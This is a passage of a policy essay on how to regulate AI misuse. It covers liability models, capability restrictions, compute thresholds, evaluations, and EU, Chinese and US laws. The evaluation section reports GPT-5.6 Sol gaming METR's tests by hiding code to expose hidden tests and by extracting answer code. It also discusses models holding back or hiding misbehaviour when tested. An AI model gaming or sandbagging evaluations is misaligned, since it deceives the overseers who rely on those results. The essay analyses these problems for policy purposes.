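| Regulator who thinks the harm is 200 | 3.0 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 3.1 |

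Poor knowledge is therefore a better argument against regulating small harms than against regulating large ones. With the large harm, liability makes the developer behave as if the harm were 25, so a regulator would have to underestimate it more than fortyfold to do worse than liability. With the small harm, a regulator would beat liability only if it estimated the harm at between 10 and about 49. Even a perfect regulator would save only 0.3, and the agency's running costs could easily exceed that.

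The two regulators in the table err in opposite directions, but reversing their errors doesn't change the conclusion. With a regulator that overestimated the large harm tenfold, the total cost would be 7.0, still far below 40.9. One that underestimated the small harm tenfold would require no precautions, and the result would be the same as under liability.

The result depends on the developer having limited assets and a chance of escaping liability. A developer that could pay 1,000 and was certain to be held liable would choose the best level of precaution without a regulator. Precautions are also cheap in the example. If the only effective precaution were to give up a model worth 100, overestimating the danger would be much more expensive.

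### When precautions add to the danger

Shavell assumes in his model that more precaution never raises the risk, so a confused regulator can waste money or do too little but can't make an accident more likely. That assumption can fail for dual-use capabilities, because a rule that keeps an AI model that finds software flaws from criminals may also keep it from the people who repair those flaws.

Suppose the regulator facing the harm of 1,000 requires spending of 2.3, but on a precaution that raises the chance of disaster from 4%, its level under liability, to 5%. Expected harm rises from 40 to 50, and the total cost is 52.3, which is worse than having no regulator. If the harm were 20, the same one-point increase would add only 0.2 to expected harm.

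When a capability could do great harm, a regulator can be badly wrong about the amount of damage and still decide well, but only if it is right about whether a restriction would help. Those judgments require different knowledge, because a biologist might be able to estimate how many people a pathogen would kill without knowing whether a particular restriction would slow down a terrorist more than it slowed down vaccine research.

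### What a capability restriction can target

Shavell's framework doesn't specify which precautions to require. Anderljung and Hazell address this more directly. They use their Misuse Chain, which runs from the capability to the harm to the response, to sort the measures companies and governments could take.

Measures at the capability stage can target the AI model itself. A developer can train the model to be bad at harmful tasks, as OpenAI did by removing violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. The developer can also block certain uses, or turn away certain users after checking them against lists of known scammers and suspected terrorists. Other measures target what people need to build a model, such as chips, data and research findings. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 partly for this reason. A third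 option is to control something other than AI that the offender needs, such as chemicals for making a toxin or realistic social media accounts for spreading propaganda.

Measures at the harm stage limit the damage once the misuse is under way. For example, an email provider might filter out scams. Measures at the response stage include punishing the offender, compensating victims and changing the rules. In 2019, a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until he told them how he had produced them. Partly in response, the US government's website for public comments added tests to keep out automated submissions.

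Some measures at the capability stage make misuse easier to trace without blocking any use. A company can put an invisible watermark in its model's output, or keep records that let police with a warrant trace a text to a user. A hospital can still use the model to test its own security, but an extortionist who uses it is easier to catch. Because these measures make punishing misuse more effective, a government can combine capability-based and misuse-based rules. But a watermark can be removed by having another model paraphrase the text, and keeping records of everyone's output threatens their privacy.

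Anderljung and Hazell say it might generally be preferable to act at the harm or response stage, when people can see what someone produced and how they used it. A developer deciding in advance what to block knows much less. DALL-E 2 once blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, while a user could get around a ban on violent images by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. But there are many exceptions. Drone makers program their products to stop at the edge of restricted areas, and an international treaty bans the possession of chemical weapons as well as their use.

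### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They propose judging it with two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is how much a measure reduces misuse divided by how much it reduces legitimate use. Their verbal definition inverts this second ratio, but their formula has it in the order given here, which is the one that makes sense. Apart from the cost of running it, a measure does more good than harm when the product of the two ratios exceeds 1.

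Suppose a model's legitimate uses are worth 100 and its misuse does 10 of harm. A filter prevents 30% of the harm but also destroys 10% of the legitimate value. The Value Ratio (harm divided by legitimate value) is 0.1, and the Targetedness Ratio (the share of harm prevented divided by the share of value destroyed) is 3. Their product is 0.3, so the filter is not worthwhile, since it prevents 3 of harm but destroys 10 of value. If misuse did 200 of harm, the same filter would prevent 60 of harm and still destroy 10 of value, and the product would be 6. A crude measure can therefore be worthwhile if the harm is large enough.

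Misusing a capability and restricting it can both affect third parties. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, which would make email less useful for everyone. Restrictions that cut off academics' access to frontier models make society worse at finding those models' flaws.

In Anderljung and Hazell's own summary of the paper, the case for restricting a capability is strongest when some or all of three conditions hold:

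- **The harm is especially large.** Some tools do more harm than good, such as DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothes in photographs, and little is lost if nobody can use them. If a tool is valuable but the possible harm is severe, it is worth spending more to design a precise restriction.
- **Other measures don't work well enough.** It is very hard to defend against a nuclear weapon, and threatening to retaliate is dangerous, so governments try to stop the weapons from spreading.
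- **The restriction can be precise.** A developer can look for customers who repeatedly produce suspicious output, for example, and leave the others alone.

Shavell's concerns about offenders who can't pay or won't be caught fall under the second condition. But that condition also covers whether potential victims can protect themselves, which his model leaves out and which is important for phishing.

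### Toxins and phishing

In 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and set it to search for them instead. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. These were only predictions, and an attacker would still have to make the chemical and spread it.

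Restriction looks justified in this case. A chemical attack could kill many people, there are too many possible targets to protect, and punishment would come too late. A restriction could also be fairly precise. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers offer such programs only through their own servers, block results above some level of toxicity, and have an approval process for researchers who need them to develop countermeasures. Most drug researchers are looking for non-toxic molecules, so they would lose little.

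A capable attacker could get around a restriction on MegaSyn by building his own version, since its creators used public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is still worth reducing the number of people who could cause such harm. That is reasonable, but the restriction would mainly stop less skilled attackers, who are also the least likely to be able to make the chemical. Anderljung and Hazell think measures outside AI, such as requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders, probably matter more.

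Automation clearly helps with spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personalised message that seems to come from someone the victim trusts. In 2018, researchers built a system that sent phishing tweets much faster than a person could, and in a small experiment about as many people clicked on the links. Phishers are also hard to catch and often can't pay for the harm they do, so Shavell's factors seem to favour prevention.

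But preventing phishing doesn't require restricting what a model can write. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Anderljung and Hazell doubt that a developer could block phishing messages without also blocking ordinary emails, and they expect determined criminals to retrain a model to write phishing messages anyway. The Targetedness Ratio would be poor, and because far more people write honest emails than phishing ones, even a low rate of false alarms would affect many honest users. An email provider is better placed to stop phishing because it can check whether the sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts, without needing to know whether a machine wrote the message.

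Anderljung and Hazell would still have developers act against phishing by keeping records of suspicious requests and investigating or restricting the accounts that make them repeatedly. This works only while criminals use models on the developer's servers.

They offer no figures for either case and call for research to estimate the tradeoff. Some of the missing numbers matter more than others. An official could misjudge the death toll of a chemical attack by a factor of ten and still be right to put the most toxic predictions behind an approval process. But he would need to know how much better the restricted program was than one an attacker could build or download for free. If it was no better, the restriction would inconvenience researchers while preventing almost no attacks.

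## Can capability be measured well enough to write into law?

A law that restricts dangerous AI models needs a *trigger*, a test that determines which models or companies it covers. The obvious trigger is the dangerous capability itself, but capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody can measure them in a model that doesn't exist yet. Legislators have therefore mostly used the amount of computing used to train the model. They could also use evaluation scores or the developer's spending.

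### Counting operations

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's *training compute* is the total number of these steps that went into training it. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, gives an approximation that works for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

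The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

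The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would be just over the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one example from the guidelines, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip has a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends requiring developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them could reveal a false report.

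The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP may really have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. The largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate a 30% error equals only about two months of growth.

Deciding what to count is harder. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten must count the computing for all 100. It need not count failed experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model that falls below the threshold. A regulator can settle such questions only with a good deal of technical knowledge, and will have to settle them again when training methods change.

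### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the best available way to identify models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Erben and colleagues, in a study that shares a title and an author with that paper, found that more training compute was associated with better next-token prediction across 231 language models.

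None of this research singles out a particular number. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably chose 10^25 to cover models at least as good as the best available when legislators were drafting the Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that supporters of California's SB 1047 mostly defended 10^26 as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4, and that no finding in the field linked that figure to catastrophic risk.

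Erben and colleagues advised the EU to move to 10^26 as well. They thought the lower figure would capture too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and they wanted regulators to focus on the ten to twenty most advanced models.

People who want international limits on AI disagree much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for such agreements, four of which name a compute threshold. Their thresholds for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and those for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25. Because experts differ by a factor of a thousand, a legislature can't claim that its number is a settled scientific finding.

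### How the link to capability has loosened

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, states that a training threshold can work only if advanced models require large clusters of monitored chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

More efficient training weakens the second condition. As developers find better data and methods, they need less compute to reach the same capability, so new models just under a fixed compute threshold are more capable every year.

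Distillation also makes training compute a weaker measure of capability, because a small model trained on a large model's outputs gains some of the large model's ability with much less compute. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce those outputs, unless the outputs are public, but they don't count the compute used to train the large model. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 10^24 to distill it into a small one. The small model could be well below the threshold even though it couldn't exist without the large one.

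A model can also do more if it has more computing power during use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers, and it reliably does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. Other leading developers soon copied this approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan judged that o1-mini, the smaller version, was almost certainly outside SB 1047's definition, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

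*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates how large this gap could be. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These are round numbers, not measurements, but they show how a developer could stay a hundredfold below a threshold and still have the capability.

A government could instead try to monitor computing when models are used. Ansari rated twenty ways to do this and found that commercial technology for fifteen of them was already in production. But none was adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it, and they largely couldn't monitor models running on people's own computers. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but aren't enough on their own.

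The link between compute and capability is especially weak for the capabilities that worry governments most. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. A law about pathogens or computer break-ins concerns individual tasks. A biology model trained with modest compute could be more dangerous in its field than a much larger chatbot.

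Distributed training threatens the other condition, that advanced models need large, monitored clusters. If developers could train a dangerous model across many small, legal clusters, there would be no large cluster to monitor. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Lowering the permitted size would mean tracking far more people's hardware.

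Checking what developers report is also a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify a developer's compute figures. As Heim and Koessler said, outsiders can check compute, but that is little use until a government arranges for someone to do it.

### Would the rules cover more developers every year?

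The economist Robin Hanson objects that any such rule will have to cover more and more over time. He estimates on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range of three- to thirtyfold. A regulator that wants to keep controlling the same level of capability must therefore cover more companies and countries every year, with no obvious place to stop. It might need to watch only specialised chips and data centres at first, but ordinary hardware later. Since Hanson sees no clear line between AI and other software, he fears that the regulator could end up regulating most computing.

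If a capability costs $1 billion today and its cost falls tenfold each year, it would cost $1 million in three years. At the slow end of Hanson's range it would cost $37 million by then, and at the fast end $37,000. Dozens of firms can afford $1 billion, and a great many individuals can afford $37,000.

But his figure is for the cost of answering questions, and the cost of training a model that can answer them may fall at a different rate. The objection requires only that costs fall, but how soon a regulator is overwhelmed depends heavily on how fast they fall.

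*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many AI models will exceed two compute thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. By the end of 2028, the paper projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. These figures combine projected growth in computing for AI with the assumption that developers will keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The data included only notable models, which probably makes the estimates too low, but some of the models counted would fall outside any one country's law.

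So raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues advised, would help for only a few years. A threshold that moves with the frontier works much better. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

Hanson thinks this kind of rule might make sense if the danger is that AI systems will escape human control, because the most powerful systems might restrain the weaker ones. But he argues that if regulation held back the most powerful systems a lot, other developers would catch up and the rule would have to cover them too.

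A moving threshold makes less sense for misuse. An extortionist only needs a model good enough to break into a hospital's systems, and a model that can do this today will still be dangerous when it is two generations old unless hospitals have improved their defences. Erben and colleagues describe the same dilemma for compute. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while better defences and a regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it. A regulator that raises the threshold to keep its workload manageable accepts that older dangerous models will go unregulated, and Hanson is right that the alternative is a regime that keeps growing.

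### What a test can show

Evaluations avoid the problem of proxies by testing the capability directly. If a model breaks into a test server and the testers confirm this from the records, it can break into that kind of server. But if the model fails, the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or a badly worded request, or it may have held back because it recognised the test. A failed test shows only that these testers couldn't get the model to do the task, and an attacker who tries something else might succeed.

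Repeating the test helps, but it can't rule out a low success rate. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing all 100. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes.

It therefore matters a great deal whether a law restricts models shown to have a capability or permits release only when the developer has shown that a model lacks it. One convincing success is enough to show that a model has the capability, but no test can strictly show that it doesn't. The most a developer can offer is evidence that skilled people with good tools tried hard to elicit the capability and failed.

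### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the games, and it determines, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives the model's scores under two harnesses.

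The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's model did far better with it, at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
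|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result under the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard result.

OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest a similar effect.

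News coverage often compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Under the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but an official trying to judge how quickly the danger was growing could easily have made the same mistake as the journalists.

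If a law applied to any model that scored above 80%, GPT-6 Astra would be exempt under one harness and covered under the other. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score should matter more for a law on misuse, because an attacker will use whatever works best. But a better harness may appear after the regulator has approved the model, and the score could then triple without any change to the model.

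These games don't measure danger, and ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity of the real world. The problem with harnesses is just as serious for a test of hacking, where the attacker can choose the tools.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A more basic difficulty arose when METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

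GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with this harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to score it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

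The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. When it counted them as failures, which is its usual practice, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the figure was more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

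If a law set the threshold at a 40-hour working week, the first figure would exempt the model and the other two would cover it. Legislators could write a scoring rule into the statute, but it isn't clear what the rule should be. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without it, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Skill at exploiting bugs in a test is also a warning sign for anyone worried about computer break-ins.

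METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. That may well be right, but it is an expert's judgement, and part of the evidence came from the company whose model was being evaluated. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

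METR added that it might become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator relying on tests would have the same problem, because a clean result could mean that a model was safer or that it was better at hiding misbehavior.

Combining many tests would make a law less dependent on the flaws of any one. Another study for the European Commission's research service, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes using a statistical method, principal components analysis, to reduce models' scores on varied benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability. This could identify the most advanced models without counting FLOPs. But it would measure general ability rather than danger, and if every test used a poor harness, the combined score would be too low.

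Capability triggers can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Less testing would be a serious loss while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

### Counting money

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed an entity-based rule as an alternative, published through the Carnegie Endowment. It would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

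Supporters of regulating companies based on their spending argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators without technical training can follow which firms are at the frontier and what they spend, even if they can't follow changes in training methods. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a few firms.

It would also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Risks can also come from a combination of models, such as a highly capable one without dangerous biology knowledge and a weaker one with it.

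Regulating the company rather than the model also avoids some awkward definitions. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, someone has to decide whether an updated model is new. An entity-based law could instead require the company to report at regular intervals on any major capabilities it had discovered, and separately before any decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially.

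One weakness of a spending threshold is that a company could stay below it by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that it would be easy to spot in an industry with so few frontier firms. Their reply is convincing when applied to the largest developers.

They have a much weaker answer to the danger from models behind the frontier. If cheaper training lets a small company build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a spending trigger won't cover it. They suggest a separate entity-based rule if only a manageable number of firms can build such models, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many can, but they admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem. The falling costs Hanson describes make this a serious gap, because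 in a few years a small firm may have the capabilities that only billion-dollar developers have today.

The spending line will also need updating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A firm could spend $1 billion without ever reaching that level, and as budgets grow, more firms below it will cross the spending line. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, which seems right but is still a forecast.

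Of all these triggers, spending requires the least technical judgement. Large companies already keep accounts, and auditors know how to check them. Someone still has to decide whether a particular project at a company like Alphabet counts as general-purpose AI research, but officials don't have to choose a harness or decide what to do about cheating. However, spending doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The trigger would apply equally to a company with harmless models and one with dangerous models if they spent the same, and it would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

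How much this matters depends on what the law does to the companies it covers. If they only have to run tests and disclose the results, wrongly including a harmless company only creates some unnecessary paperwork. But banning a model because its developer had spent $1 billion would make no sense, since a ban needs evidence about what the model can do. An accountant could decide which companies have to run the tests, but deciding on a ban would take someone who can judge whether 11 hours or 270 was the better answer.

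## Which approach have governments taken?

Most governments combine several approaches. The European Union's AI Act restricts particular uses, puts extra duties on providers of the largest models, and bans some systems because of what they can produce. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in December 2026, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). It does have a criminal law that covers sexual deepfakes, several state laws on frontier developers, and a presidential order that covers voluntary testing and the prosecution of hackers.

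| Measure | What it covers | Kind of rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Uses such as inferring emotions at work or school | Mostly use-based | Since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Hiring, credit and other sensitive uses | Use-based | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The most advanced general-purpose models | Capability-based | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
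| EU AI Act, new bans | Systems that generate sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Capability-based | From 2 December 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public | Use-based | Since August 2023 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms that host them | Misuse-based | Crimes since May 2025, platform duties since May 2026 |
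| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Capability-based and entity-based | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with both a model above 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Capability-based and entity-based | From January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking skills, and people who hack with AI | Capability-based but voluntary, plus misuse-based | Since June 2026 |

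### The European Union

The use-based part of the AI Act affects the most businesses, but nobody has enforced its main duties yet. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams and scoring people for credit. For most of them, the company that makes the system checks its own compliance before selling it, and national authorities can check later. Some users of these systems, such as banks that score loan applicants, will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The Commission was still collecting comments on a template for that assessment in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

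These high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, so officials can't rely entirely on compute. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must address dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping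 controls on tech giants*.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work.

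So far, the AI Office seems to have used these powers mainly to request information. It sent its first formal requests in late August (24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

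In November, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The same month, several advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders, urging the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. This suggests the Commission had not yet taken those steps.

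The letter also complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify their compute figures and test results. In practice, the companies still make most of the technical judgements, and the AI Office has only begun to check them.

### China

China's main rules cover services and place few requirements on a developer until it offers one to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without making it publicly available in China. A public service must exclude content that the state forbids, such as incitement to overthrow the government. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

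For the assessment, China's cybersecurity standards committee advised providers in 2024 to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Such a test mostly measures whether the safeguards block forbidden content. It reveals much less about what an expert could get the model to do, so a service could pass even if its model was very good at breaking into networks.

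Chinese authorities have enforced these rules more than European officials have enforced the AI Act. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 346 services had registered by the end of March 2025. In the AlienChat case, the authorities used ordinary criminal law instead of these rules.

China has since added rules, effective 15 July 2026, for services that imitate human companions. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their customised agents before that date, the South China Morning Post reported, so the rules affected companies before regulators had to enforce them.

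### Sexual deepfakes

The EU and the United States have both legislated against non-consensual sexual images, but at different points in the Misuse Chain. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes the person who publishes an intimate image without consent, whether the image is real or fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child.

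An American prosecutor has to prove who published the image and that the person shown did not consent, but doesn't need to know how the image generator works or even which one the offender used. A European official has to judge the generator, which is fairly easy for an application sold for undressing people in photographs but harder for a general-purpose model, because the model can't detect whether the person in a picture has consented. To be sure of complying, a developer might have to block all realistic nude images.

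The American law also puts a duty on companies to take images down, which a conviction alone would not do. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this.

It is too early to know how well the EU's ban works. Before the ban, the Commission had to rely on other laws. When sexual images made with Grok appeared on X, it used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to begin formally investigating the company in January 2026.

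### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to adopting a stricter capability-based law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Several large AI companies and some of California's members of Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large model. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were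 developing.

Newsom's two main objections support different alternatives. The first, that small models can be dangerous, implies that the state needs a better way to identify dangerous capabilities, while the second, that the danger depends on the setting, implies that it needs use-based rules. But use-based rules would do little about a small biology model that a terrorist runs at home, which is the sort of model the first objection concerns.

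Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was no better at detecting danger, but SB 53 demands much less of the companies it covers. It mainly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state seek damages from careless developers.

Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

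SB 53 leaves the hardest judgements to the developer, which decides what level of capability is dangerous and what to do when a model reaches it. The state mainly has to check whether the developer did what it promised. That takes far less technical knowledge, but the law gives officials little power over a developer that sets its thresholds too high or writes vague promises. The law has applied only since January 2026, so there has been little time to see how courts would treat such promises.

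New York's RAISE Act is similar. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no one can have tested it in court yet.

The Illinois legislature passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before the first federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute. According to the summary, such state laws require developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

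Use-based rules have done worse in the states. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk uses of AI in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. The state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice before any court had ruled on the original. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

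Colorado and the EU retreated from broad use-based rules before enforcing them, while laws on frontier developers went ahead. One likely reason is that use-based rules affect thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and hospitals, whereas the frontier laws affect a few companies that already test their models. That would make the frontier laws easier to pass, but it doesn't show that they are better.

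### The president's order and the White House accord

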